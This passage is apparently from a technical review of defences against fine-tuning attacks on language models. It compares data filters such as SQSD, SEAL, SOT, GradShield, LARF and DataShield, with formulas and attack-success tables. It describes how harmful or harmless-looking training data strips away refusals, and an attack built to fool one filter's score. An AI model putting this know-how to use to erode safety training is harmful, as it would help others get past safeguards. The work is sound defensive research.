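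Lists and mathematics dominated the high-scoring examples. To test the effect of format, He and colleagues rewrote only the responses in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, for instance by adding "1." at the start. The ASR rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. The questions stayed the same, so this is better evidence that the list format itself harms safety than Hsiung and colleagues' clusters of similar examples. It also fits the finding that the opening tokens matter most, since a list changes how an answer begins.

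He and colleagues were trying to explain the damage rather than build a defence, so they mostly trained on the flagged data instead of removing it. Their closest test of filtering used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on the 100 lowest-scoring problems gave an ASR of 19.4%, against 41.0% for random problems. Accuracy on new problems was 19.2% with the lowest-scoring problems and 21.0% with the random ones, but the model already scored 18.4% before this training, so neither version learned much from only 100 examples.

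Bi-Anchoring did less well in later tests by Li and colleagues, who developed LARF. They argue that its gradient signal becomes noisy as responses get longer. Fine-tuning Llama-3 on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that Bi-Anchoring ranked riskiest raised the model's ASR on DirectHarm4 to 49%, about twice the figure for random examples. On Llama-3.1, the ranking did worse than random selection: the flagged examples gave an ASR of 11%, compared with 22.5% for random ones.

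### SQSD

A gradient at the starting weights shows only where training on harmful data would begin. Wang and colleagues instead used the directions described in the previous section, which run from the original weights to the end of full training runs on harmful or safe data. Their score, SQSD (sample-level quantification of safety degradation), measures how far one step on an example would move the weights along each direction:

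$$\text{SQSD}(z) = \sum_m \left[\left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z)\rVert},\, \hat V_{\text{danger},m}\right\rangle - \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z)\rVert},\, \hat V_{\text{safety},m}\right\rangle\right]$$

Here $\Delta W_m(z)$ is the change the step would make to the $m$-th weight matrix with a LoRA correction, and $\hat V$ is a direction scaled to length 1. Dividing each change by its own length removes the advantage of short answers. Without that division, the difference in ASR between the riskiest and safest groups of Dolly examples fell from 68.7 to 12.5 percentage points.

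By the same first-order argument, a training step on $z$ moves the weights towards the harmful model if that model assigns the response a higher probability than the original model does. A high SQSD score therefore roughly means that the response is more probable under the harmful model than under the safe one, even if it is about a harmless topic such as parenting or holiday plans.

To test the ranking, Wang and colleagues took five groups of 1,000 examples at intervals from top to bottom and trained a separate model on each group. The table shows the ASRs for Dolly. The reward model is an existing safety scorer that uses only the text of each example.

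| Target model and ranking method | Riskiest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SQSD | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Bi-Anchoring | 3.5% | 28.9% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, reward model | 59.8% | 14.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SQSD | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Bi-Anchoring | 56.6% | 50.4% | 35.6% | 22.2% | 16.9% |
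| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | 67.6% | 43.3% | 18.6% | 37.8% | 20.2% |

SQSD put the five groups in the right order in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction. The reward model got the order right much less often, but it separated the extremes well, with an average difference of 43.8 points between the riskiest and safest groups, against 49.9 for SQSD. That is surprisingly strong for a method that doesn't use the target model's internals, and it suggests that more can be learned about safety-degrading examples from text alone than the failures of content classifiers imply.

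SQSD also needs much more preparation than Bi-Anchoring. It uses 3,000 harmful examples for the danger direction and about 10,000 preference examples for the safety direction. It also needs a trial fine-tuning run to find weights where safety is changing quickly, because the scores work well only when computed there. Wang and colleagues usually took the most sensitive checkpoint, but in at least three of the 12 combinations they switched to a lower-ranked one because the first choice did not predict the damage consistently. A provider scoring a new dataset could not make that switch, because it would not have measured the damage yet, so the reported results are probably somewhat optimistic.

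Scores from one model carried over only partly to another. When Qwen3-8B scored Dolly for Llama-3.1-8B, the five groups stayed in the right order, but even the safest group produced an ASR of 28.0%, compared with 4.7% for a group selected using Llama's own scores. Qwen3-8B's scores worked better for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, where the safest groups produced ASRs of 7.1% and 2.0%.

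### SEAL

A provider can also learn how much weight each example should have. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, set this up as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}\left(\theta_w\right) \quad\text{where } \theta_w \text{ minimises } \sum_{i} w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

The inner problem fine-tunes the model on the customer's examples, each with a weight $w_i$, and produces the model $\theta_w$. The outer problem adjusts those weights to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$, the fine-tuned model's average loss on a set of safe examples. Solving the inner problem afresh after every adjustment would take far too long, so SEAL updates everything together. It trains one copy of the model on both the safe data and the weighted customer data, and a second copy on the weighted customer data alone. After each step, it compares their losses on the same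 customer example:

$$\text{gap}_i = \ell(z_i;\theta_{\text{both}}) - \ell(z_i;\theta_{\text{customer}})$$

SEAL lowers an example's weight when the gap is positive and raises it when the gap is negative, and a larger gap causes a larger change. If the loss is 2.1 for the copy also trained on safe data ($\theta_{\text{both}}$) and 1.6 for the other ($\theta_{\text{customer}}$), the gap is 0.5. Training on the safe data has made this example harder to fit, so SEAL lowers its weight. The inner product is the same in both directions, so if a step on a customer example raises the safety loss, a step on the safe data raises the loss on that example. SEAL measures this conflict over thousands of steps rather than one.

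To save memory, Shen and colleagues dropped the second copy in their experiments and treated its loss as zero, reasoning that a large model could fit every example almost perfectly. This makes an example's weight fall in proportion to its loss, so difficult but harmless examples may rank low along with unsafe ones. The lowest-ranked examples from one run included an answer that sympathised with a wish to train a dog to attack people, but also a plain statement that the European University Association's headquarters are in Brussels.

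The main experiment mixed 90,000 ordinary examples from the SlimOrca instruction dataset with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. SEAL kept the top 80%. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on all the data, so a 50% win rate means no difference. On HEx-PHI, Llama-3-8B won 69.3% of comparisons after SEAL and 56.3% after random removal. A model can win by phrasing a refusal better, so these win rates are not ASRs.

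The safe data also came from SlimOrca, so the ranker may have learned partly to recognise SlimOrca examples, whether or not it learned anything about safety. When Shen and colleagues used only harmless data and kept 90% of it, SEAL's advantage nearly vanished. On HEx-PHI, it won 52.6% of comparisons, slightly fewer than random removal at 53.5%. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness on Dolly. Fine-tuning Llama-3 on the examples SEAL ranked riskiest gave an attack success rate of 28% on DirectHarm4, compared with 55% for random examples.

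SEAL also takes a lot of compute. Training the ranker took 14 to 20 hours, compared with 16 hours for ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset. A provider can reuse the ranking, and rankings from models with 2.8 and 3.8 billion parameters still helped when Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model. But when they kept only 20% of the data, random selection improved safety by 15.2 points and SEAL by about 14.5, so most of SEAL's improvement in that test seems to come from training on less data.

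### Optimal transport

*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) also learns a weight for each example, but without fine-tuning a model to do so. Its method, Safety Optimal Transport (SOT), relies on hidden states instead of gradients. Optimal transport measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another, as if each were a pile of earth. SOT treats the weighted training data as one pile $P(w)$, a set of safe examples as a second pile $Q$, and a set of harmful examples as a third, $M$. It then chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

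$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{OT}(P(w), Q) - \lambda\,\text{OT}(P(w), M)$$

where $\lambda$ is 0.5 by default. The first term pulls the training data towards the safe examples, and the second pushes it away from the harmful ones. The cost of moving weight between two examples is 1 minus the cosine of their hidden states, taken at the last token of the final layer.

Suppose there is one safe reference example and one harmful one. Training example A is at a distance of 0.2 from the safe example and 0.9 from the harmful one, while B is at 0.7 and 0.3. With equal weights, the objective is $0.5 \times (0.45 - 0.60) = -0.075$. Moving all the weight to A lowers it to $0.5 \times (0.2 - 0.9) = -0.35$, so SOT gives A more weight. With many reference examples, the training data has to cover all of them, so each training example's weight depends on which others are available. Gradient methods score each training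 example separately, so its score does not depend on the others.

After learning the weights, SOT keeps the top 80% of examples and weights them differently in the training loss. The researchers tested it on 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. They used 50 safe examples from the customer's own task and 5,000 harmful ones from a public dataset. On SlimOrca, the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B was 42.6% without a defence, 36.0% after random removal, 36.1% with SEAL and 19.7% with SOT. SEAL had 50 safe examples in this comparison, far fewer than in its original experiments.

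The push and the pull both contributed. The push alone gave 44.1%, no better than ordinary training, and penalised a harmless description of a television news programme because it mentioned crime. The pull alone gave 22.4%, but it accepted a request to put a string of pornographic search terms into lower case because the answer followed the instruction well. Most of the benefit came from removing examples, which gave 20.5% without reweighting, compared with 37.7% for reweighting alone.

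SOT's weakest point is the safe reference set. When the researchers replaced the 50 task examples with general safety data, the ASR rose to 54.3%, which is worse than with no defence. SOT seems to work largely by recognising what the customer's normal data looks like and treating anything unusual as suspect. This is a sensible way to catch harmful examples mixed into a dataset, but it offers less protection when the normal data itself causes the damage. It also requires somebody to check a few dozen of the customer's examples by hand. Scoring is quick by comparison, taking about 11 minutes for 5,000 examples.

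### GradShield

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, started from the question a provider would ideally answer for every example, namely how much safer the final model would be without it:

$$\text{FIHS}^*(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Safety}(\theta^*_{\setminus z})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Safety}(\theta^*)\right]$$

FIHS stands for finetuning implicit harmfulness score. The model $\theta^*$ is trained on everything, and $\theta^*_{\setminus z}$ is trained on everything except $z$. Computing the score directly would require a separate training run for each example. Hu and colleagues proved that, for bounded updates and a small constant learning rate, the score equals the learning rate times an inner product averaged over training, plus an error that grows with the number of steps.

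Their practical score simplifies this further by using only the original weights $\theta_0$ and a single harmful request $q$:

$$\text{FIHS}(z) = \left\langle g\left(\nabla\ell(z;\theta_0)\right),\ \nabla S(\theta_0; q)\right\rangle, \qquad S = \text{logit}(\text{"I"}) - \text{logit}(\text{"Sure"})$$

The function $g$ represents whatever the optimiser does to the gradient, and a logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token. $S$ compares "I", which begins refusals such as "I cannot", with "Sure", which begins compliant answers. Because $S$ rises with safety, a positive FIHS means a step on $z$ would make the model less safe.

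The score held up in two checks even though it relies on only one request and two words. Scores from a single request had a correlation of 0.92 with the average from nine others. Hu and colleagues also tested an attack that starts every harmful answer with "I can help with this" to fool the score. The attack success rate was 7% with GradShield and 100% without it.

The main experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, and counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. The attack success rate (ASR) was 98% with no defence, 75% after filtering with OpenAI's moderation tool, 7% with Llama Guard and 1% with GradShield, and the quality of the summaries hardly changed. SEAL left the ASR at 98%, but its ranker was designed for datasets of 100,000 examples and had far less data to learn from here.

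Llama Guard's 7% shows that a content classifier can handle most openly harmful examples. The gap between Llama Guard and GradShield was much larger on Qi and colleagues' identity-shifting examples, which contain no harmful wording. Llama Guard reduced the ASR on these only from 75% to 53%, while GradShield reduced it to 1%.

GradShield depends on the safety of the model that computes its scores. When that model had already trained on some harmful data, the scores no longer separated harmful examples from harmless ones, and models trained on the filtered data were unsafe.

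### Removing a fixed share or adapting the threshold

After ranking examples, a filter still needs a rule for how many to remove. SEAL and SOT fix the fraction that a filter may remove, which was 20% in their main experiments. GradShield sets its threshold from the data.

The provider first fine-tunes the model on all the examples and tests it. If the model is safe enough, the provider doesn't filter the data. Otherwise, GradShield computes the scores and fits both a single bell curve and a mixture of two bell curves to them. If the mixture fits much better, GradShield treats the data as two groups and sets the threshold at the highest score in the lower group. If not, it sets the threshold two standard deviations above the mean. The provider then retrains the original model on the examples below the threshold. If the new model is still unsafe, the threshold moves down, and if it performs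 its task poorly, the threshold moves up. After a set number of failures, the provider rejects the job.

Hu and colleagues tested this on datasets of 1,000 examples with different shares of harmful data. The last column, calculated for comparison, gives the number of harmful examples that would remain if a filter with a perfect ranking removed exactly 20% of the data.

| Harmful share | ASR, no filter | ASR, one round | ASR, two rounds | Harmful examples left by a perfect 20% cut |
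|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1% | not needed | 0 |
| 30% | 98% | 2% | not needed | 100 |
| 50% | 98% | 26% | 1% | 300 |
| 70% | 99% | 45% | 0% | 500 |
| 90% | 97% | 95% | 25% | 700 |

Removing a fixed 20% of the data could fail badly when more than 20% is harmful, because some harmful examples would remain, and ten were enough to break the models that Qi and colleagues attacked. When less than 20% is harmful, the cut also removes harmless examples, which make up half of what is removed if 10% of the data is harmful. A provider could remove a larger share, but would need to know roughly how much of the data is harmful.

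The adaptive method's flexibility requires extra training. Hu and colleagues estimate that scoring takes about as much computation as one pass through the data, or 25% of a four-pass job. That figure excludes the initial run on unfiltered data and the retraining afterwards. If a customer's data fails the first test, the job would need nearly nine passes instead of four, and more if the threshold has to change, while clean data adds almost no computation. The method also relies on the safety test to decide when to stop, so it cannot catch a hidden behaviour that the test does not trigger.

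Ordinary data is harder for both approaches. Hu and colleagues always added harmful or identity-shifting examples to their training data, and these tend to form a separate group with high scores. Alpaca has no such group. If its scores followed a single bell curve, the two-standard-deviation rule would remove about 2% of the examples, which would probably do little against damage that builds up gradually across the whole dataset. A fixed budget would remove more, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Li and colleagues filtered a coding dataset and a medical one before fine-tuning Llama-3.1. On the coding data, the attack success rate was 14.5% with a random baseline, 10.75% with Bi-Anchoring and 11% with SEAL. On the medical data, it was 11% with the random baseline, 20.5% with Bi-Anchoring and 18% with SEAL.

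## How do filters score whole examples from one model's hidden states?

These filters run each training example through a safety-aligned model and compare the example's hidden state with those of refusals and harmful answers. They don't need gradients or a trained ranker, so one GPU can score tens of thousands of examples in under an hour. The two main methods, LARF and compliance DataShield, are good at finding the most damaging thousand examples in a dataset. Removing the riskiest fifth of the data protects a model much less reliably, and models fine-tuned on the filtered data often still answer far more harmful requests than the original models.

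### Choosing a layer

Hidden states differ from layer to layer, so a filter's designers must choose which layer to read. Li and colleagues, who developed LARF, looked for the layer that most affects refusals. They scaled the weights of one layer at a time up or down by 10% or 20% and counted how many prompts the model refused in each case.

Their prompts were 110 harmless requests with dangerous-sounding verbs, such as "kill time". Safety-aligned models wrongly refuse some requests like these, and small changes in the weights can tip such borderline cases either way. An openly dangerous request would probably draw a refusal at every setting and reveal little. The sensitivity of layer $l$ is

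$$k_l = \max_{\alpha \in \{0.1,\,0.2\}} \frac{c_l^{+}(\alpha) - c_l^{-}(\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

where $c_l^{+}$ is the number of refusals with the layer strengthened by a fraction $\alpha$, and $c_l^{-}$ is the number with it weakened. Layer 13 of Llama-3 had the highest sensitivity, 370. That means strengthening rather than weakening this one layer added 37 refusals at the 10% setting or 74 at the 20% setting. The most sensitive layer was also the 13th in Llama-3.1, and it was the 18th in Qwen2.5. Changes larger than 20% made many layers behave erratically.

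Li and colleagues then checked whether this layer was also the best one for ranking data. They ranked Alpaca's examples using each Llama-3 layer from 11 to 31, and fine-tuned the model separately on the 1,000 riskiest examples from each ranking. The examples selected using layer 13 produced the highest ASR on all three safety benchmarks. The layer test itself requires about 9,000 short answers for Llama-3, and a provider needs to run it only once per model.

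### LARF's score

LARF's reference set contains 100 harmful requests, five from each of 20 categories. Each request has one refusal and one harmful answer from an uncensored model. LARF records the hidden state that the chosen layer produces at the end of each answer, then averages the states of the refusals into $r_{\text{safe}}$ and those of the harmful answers into $r_{\text{unsafe}}$. A training example with hidden state $r$ receives the score

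$$\text{score} = \cos(r, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r, r_{\text{safe}})$$

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with $r_{\text{unsafe}} = (3, 4)$ and $r_{\text{safe}} = (4, 3)$. For a training example at $(1, 2)$, the cosine with the unsafe average is $11/(5\sqrt{5}) = 0.98$ and the cosine with the safe average is $10/(5\sqrt{5}) = 0.89$. The score is the difference, 0.09, so this example looks slightly more like a harmful answer than a refusal. An example at $(2, 1)$ would score −0.09. Both averages matter, as they did for Bi-Anchoring's gradients. When Li and colleagues used only the unsafe average, the examples ranked riskiest did less damage and those ranked safest did more.

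LARF scored all of Alpaca with Llama-3.1 in half an hour on one GPU. Bi-Anchoring took three hours on four GPUs, and SEAL took six hours on eight.

### Finding the riskiest examples

Li and colleagues first tested whether the ranking could identify damaging data. They fine-tuned separate copies of each model on the 1,000 riskiest examples, 1,000 random ones and the 1,000 safest, applying LoRA to all linear layers. The table shows the ASR on HarmBench, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

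| Model and dataset | Before training | Riskiest 1,000 | Random 1,000 | Safest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, Alpaca | 9.5% | 35.5% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1, Alpaca | 3.5% | 39.0% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 6.0% | 31.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3, Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 39.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1, Dolly | 3.5% | 85.0% | 51.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 6.0% | 86.5% | 36.0% | 9.5% |

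The riskiest examples did about twice as much damage as random ones, while the safest usually left the model safer than before. The examples LARF selected also did more damage than those selected by other methods in nearly every comparison. The main exception was Llama-3 on Dolly, where GradSafe's selections did more damage on two of the three benchmarks. GradSafe pairs each request with the answer "Sure" instead of the real answer and compares the resulting gradients. The comparison with SEAL is unreliable because Li and colleagues report identical ASRs for SEAL's riskiest and safest examples in all 18 settings, which is almost certainly an error.

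Length may account for part of LARF's result. The riskiest Alpaca answers were long, so the Llama-3.1 model trained on them received about 2.5 times as much answer text as the one trained on random examples. The experiment did not include a control group of random answers with the same length, so it cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of risk.

The damage also varied by topic. After training on the riskiest Alpaca examples, the models complied much more often with requests for harmful writing, such as disinformation, phishing messages and adult content. Compliance with requests about physical harm and illegal activities did not change significantly. The riskiest examples are mostly long pieces of writing, which might explain the pattern.

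### Removing the riskiest examples

The second test was closer to what a provider would do. Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of three specialised datasets, removed the 2,000 that LARF ranked riskiest, and trained on the rest. The table compares ASR on DirectHarm4 for a random baseline and after LARF's removal.

| Dataset | Llama-3 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magicoder (programming) | 28.0% → 22.0% | 14.5% → 10.25% | 37.5% → 31.5% |
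| PubMedQA (medicine) | 29.25% → 28.75% | 11.0% → 10.25% | 25.75% → 20.5% |
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 18.75% → 18.0% | 14.5% → 14.5% | 26.25% → 25.5% |

LARF lowered the ASR by 2.7 points on average, but by less than one point in five of the nine cases. For Llama-3 on PubMedQA, the difference was two answers out of 400. Results for larger models on PubMedQA were also mixed. The ASR fell from 26.25% to 20.25% for Qwen2.5-72B, but by less than a point for Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B. The filter did little harm to the models' usefulness, since scores on the programming, medical and mathematical tasks stayed within about one point of the baseline.

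These ASRs are not comparable with the HarmBench figures above, because GPT-4o judged the answers and only those it gave its highest harmfulness grade counted. The researchers also applied LoRA to just two of the seven weight matrices in each layer, which may have left less damage for a filter to prevent.

### Why removal protects less than the rankings suggest

A ranking only has to be accurate at its extremes to find the worst examples, and 1,000 examples are 2% of Alpaca. Protecting a model also requires the ranking to sort the examples in between, because most of them stay in the training data.

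Wang and colleagues checked LARF across the whole range with the same five-group test they used for SQSD. The table shows four of their six combinations of model and dataset.

| Model and dataset | Riskiest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 84.2% | 70.9% | 12.7% | 18.9% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 61.3% | 68.7% | 33.1% | 43.8% | 11.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 64.7% | 35.3% | 44.4% | 12.6% | 4.9% |
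| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 1.3% | 3.5% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 1.6% |

LARF did not put the five groups in the right order in any of the six combinations. It still separated the top group from the bottom group on Qwen3 and Llama-3.1, by as much as 83 points, but its ranking failed altogether on Llama-2. For Llama-3.1 on Dolly, the second group did more damage than the first, so a filter that removed only the first group would have kept the worst examples.

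Even a content classifier can find very damaging examples. Zhang and colleagues ranked Dolly by the probability that Llama Guard 3 assigned to each example being unsafe. Training Llama-3 on the top 1,000 gave an ASR of 82.5% on DirectHarm4, slightly higher than the 81.5% from LARF's top 1,000. But training on the 1,000 examples that Llama Guard ranked safest still gave an ASR of 66.75%, compared with 9.5% for the 1,000 that LARF ranked safest.

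Even a perfect ranking would not let a filter remove all the damage, because ordinary examples do damage too. In Li and colleagues' first test, 1,000 random Alpaca examples raised Llama-3.1's ASR from 3.5% to 18.5%. In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 examples, if each of the riskiest 2,000 does three units of damage and each of the others does one, the total is 14,000 units. Removing the riskiest 2,000 leaves 8,000 units, or 57% of the damage, while removing 2,000 at random leaves 80%. Real damage may not add up this evenly.

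Removal seems to work better on general instruction data. Wu and colleagues, who used LARF as a baseline for consensus DataShield, filtered Alpaca and trained Phi-3-medium on the result. The model's ASR on HEx-PHI was 26.3% with LARF and 59.1% with random removal. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 13.2% and 22.1%. Alpaca mixes many kinds of task, so its examples may differ more in risk than medical questions with similar short answers do. Li and colleagues nevertheless accept that filtering cannot fully prevent the loss of safety.

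### Compliance DataShield

Compliance DataShield measures how far each example would push a model along Zhang and colleagues' compliance direction, $v$. Here they compute $v$ from the answers to 100 harmful requests.

Their method chooses a layer without changing any weights. It projects the hidden state at the end of each answer onto $v$ and measures how cleanly the harmful answers separate from the refusals. The compliance-aware score (CAS) of layer $l$ is

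$$\text{CAS}(l) = \frac{v_l^\top S_{\text{between}}\, v_l}{v_l^\top \left(S_{\text{between}} + S_{\text{within}}\right) v_l}$$

where $S_{\text{between}}$ describes the spread between the averages of the two groups and $S_{\text{within}}$ describes the spread inside each group. The CAS is therefore the share of all variation along $v$ that comes from the difference between harmful answers and refusals.

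Suppose two harmful answers project to 8 and 10 at one layer, and two refusals project to 2 and 4. The group averages are 9 and 3, and the overall average is 6. The variation between groups is $2 \times (3^2 + 3^2) = 36$, and the variation within them is $4 \times 1^2 = 4$, giving a CAS of 0.9. At another layer, the harmful answers project to 4 and 10 and the refusals to 2 and 8. The groups overlap, and the CAS is only 0.1.

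The highest-scoring layers were the 14th in Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 and the 19th in Qwen2.5, each one layer after LARF's choice. LARF reads its chosen layer's output, so both methods may be reading the same states, depending on how the two teams number the layers. This agreement is reassuring because the two layer tests have almost nothing in common.

The method then gives each example a compliance shift score (CSS):

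$$\text{CSS}(x) = \left\langle \bar h(y) - \bar h(\hat y),\ \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} \right\rangle$$

Here $\bar h(y)$ is the average hidden state over the answer in the training data, and $\bar h(\hat y)$ is the average over the original model's own answer to the same prompt. The subtraction matters because training on an answer the model would have given anyway changes little. If the training answer projects to 5 and the model's own answer to 4.5, the CSS is 0.5. If the model's own answer projects to 1, the CSS is 4.

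Generating an answer to every prompt would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues replace $\bar h(\hat y)$ with the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. To check this shortcut, they compared the average CSS of sets of accepting and refusing answers with compliance ratings from GPT-4, and the correlation was above 0.9 in all three models. But this test mostly shows that the score separates acceptance from refusal. For Alpaca and Dolly, the researchers replaced the real answers with stock phrases of acceptance or refusal. Filtering ordinary data is harder, because nearly all the answers are helpful and the score must identify which ones increase compliance most.

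Compliance DataShield was usually better than LARF at finding damaging examples. Training Llama-3 on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that compliance DataShield ranked riskiest gave an attack success rate of 63.75% on DirectHarm4, compared with 50.5% for LARF's selection and 36.75% for random examples. Training on the 1,000 that compliance DataShield ranked safest gave 1.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also removed the riskiest 20% of 10,000 examples from each dataset and trained on the rest. The last column of the table, calculated for comparison, shows how much of the increase in ASR compliance DataShield prevented.

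| Model and dataset | Original model | No filter | LARF | Compliance DataShield | Increase prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 15.0% | 14.25% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.75% | 34.75% | 26.75% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.75% | 39.5% | 32.5% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 50.25% | 47.0% | 48% |
| Llama-3, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.0% | 62.5% | 60.0% | 29% |

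Only Llama-3 trained on filtered Alpaca stayed close to its original safety, and it had lost little safety even without filtering. After training on filtered Dolly, Llama-3 still answered 60% of the harmful requests, nearly five times its original rate. Compliance DataShield led LARF by about three points on Dolly, a difference that could be due to chance.

The table omits Qwen2.5 on Dolly because its unfiltered result is identical to a figure for another model and method, apparently because of a copying error. The experiment had no random-removal baseline, so part of each reduction could come from training on less data. This effect is probably small, since removing the same number of examples with GradSafe lowered Llama-3.1's ASR on Alpaca only from 61.75% to 58.25%. Zhang and colleagues did not report how well the filtered models performed ordinary tasks.

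### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues developed a more general version of this idea in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in a model's hidden states that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), they found that the more fine-tuning moved a model along such a direction, the more strongly the model showed the trait. They therefore proposed projecting training data onto the vector to flag suspicious datasets before training. Their score is the projection of the training answer minus that of the model's own answer. The compliance shift score is the same calculation with compliance as the trait.

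Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, showed how this score relates to gradient methods. Let $J_z$ be the matrix that gives the rate at which each number in the hidden state of example $z$ changes with each weight. In simplified form, the influence of training on $z$ on the trait $v$ for a later prompt $q$ is, up to sign and scale,

$$v^\top J_q J_z^\top\, \nabla_a \ell(z)$$

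where $\nabla_a \ell(z)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state. The product $J_q J_z^\top$ describes how a weight change made for $z$ carries over to $q$. Replacing it with the identity matrix, and the loss gradient with the difference between the two answers' hidden states, gives the persona-vector score. This is much faster, but it assumes that training on any example carries over to every prompt in the same way.

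That assumption may explain where the score fails. Kowal and colleagues trained models on four datasets, each half normal and half flawed, and removed the examples that each method ranked highest for malice. Projection worked better than standard influence functions, which use gradients, on extreme opinions and bad medical advice. It was less reliable on mathematics with deliberate mistakes, where the text has little to do with malice. A simpler version, which does not subtract the model's own answer, sometimes failed completely. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the simpler version, 142 with the full score and 1,161 with influence functions.

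The simpler version did well on OpenAssistant, a real conversation dataset. Training an unaligned Qwen2-7B model on all the English data raised its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training it on only the 5% of examples with the lowest projections gave a score of 0.8 and the same conversational ability. The differences in malice are small, but the result suggests that filters can remove far more than 20% of some datasets without making the model less useful.

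Those experiments measured malice, whereas *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) applied a similar method to harmful compliance in OLMo 2, an open model whose developers also released its training data. After training on 378,341 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the model complied with some harmful requests if the user added an innocent instruction such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri built a direction from 150 prompts that triggered this behaviour, then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between their two answers matched it.

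Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining lowered the share of harmful answers from 7.6% to 2.9%, while removing 30,000 at random lowered it only to 6.7%. Scores for mathematics and instruction-following did not fall. Many of the top-ranked pairs were labelling mistakes in which the "preferred" answer complied with a harmful request and the "rejected" one refused it. The direction therefore found openly harmful examples, which is easier than finding harmful examples that look harmless. The researchers also needed a model that had already acquired the fault to build the direction, so the method repaired a model after training rather than screening the data beforehand.

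### One direction from one model

LARF appears to differ from the other two methods because it compares each example with two averages. But its score can also be written as a single projection:

$$\text{score} = \left\langle \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert},\ \frac{r_{\text{unsafe}}}{\lVert r_{\text{unsafe}} \rVert} - \frac{r_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert r_{\text{safe}} \rVert} \right\rangle$$

In the example above, the direction is $(-0.2, 0.2)$, and projecting the scaled state $(0.45, 0.89)$ onto it gives the same 0.09. All three methods therefore reduce a hidden state with thousands of numbers to its position along one line. This reduction is a problem if safety involves several directions, as Wu and colleagues suspect. If a model used one direction to refuse fraud and another to refuse weapons requests, an average would blend the two, and an example that weakened only one of them might get an ordinary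 score.

The line is also specific to the model that produced it. Wu and colleagues describe a hypothetical cybersecurity example that Llama treats as harmless technical help but that makes Qwen more compliant after training. LARF's rankings differ even between closely related models. The 1,000 Alpaca examples it ranked riskiest for Llama-3.1 included 356 more list-style answers than the 1,000 it ranked riskiest for Llama-3. At least 356 examples must therefore differ between the two sets, although both models have eight billion parameters and LARF read both at layer 13.

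## Why use several safety-aligned models, and how are their scores combined?

A filter that relies on one model reflects that model's peculiarities. Wu and colleagues' method, Consensus DataShield, therefore scores every example with three safety-aligned models and averages the results. The sets of examples that any two models score as the riskiest fifth of a dataset overlap by more than half, but a third or more of the examples differ. Averaging worked much better than the two other ways of combining scores that they tried. Their experiments do not show how much of the improvement comes from using several models, because the main comparison probably changed other things too. Averaging also cannot remove an error that all the models share.

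### How much the models disagree

Wu and colleagues scored Alpaca and Dolly separately with Llama-3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Gemma-2, and took the 20% of examples that each model ranked riskiest. They compared these sets using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The average overlap between two models' choices was 0.51 on Alpaca and 0.42 on Dolly. Two random fifths of a dataset would share 4% of its examples and cover 36% between them, an overlap of 0.11, so the models' choices overlap far more than chance would predict. An overlap of 0.51 means that two models share about 68% of their choices, and 0.42 means about 59%. On Alpaca, each model flags about 8,000 of 39,799 examples, and a second model does not flag roughly 2,600 of those.

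The models agree much less about the order of the examples. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.08 on Alpaca and 0.22 on Dolly. The Alpaca figure is surprisingly low, because two models whose top fifths overlapped this much would have a correlation of about 0.29 across the whole dataset even if their orders were otherwise random. The researchers report a separate correlation for each cut-off, so the 0.08 probably describes the order among the flagged examples. That order matters for a filter that removes only the top few percent, but not for one that removes the entire top fifth.

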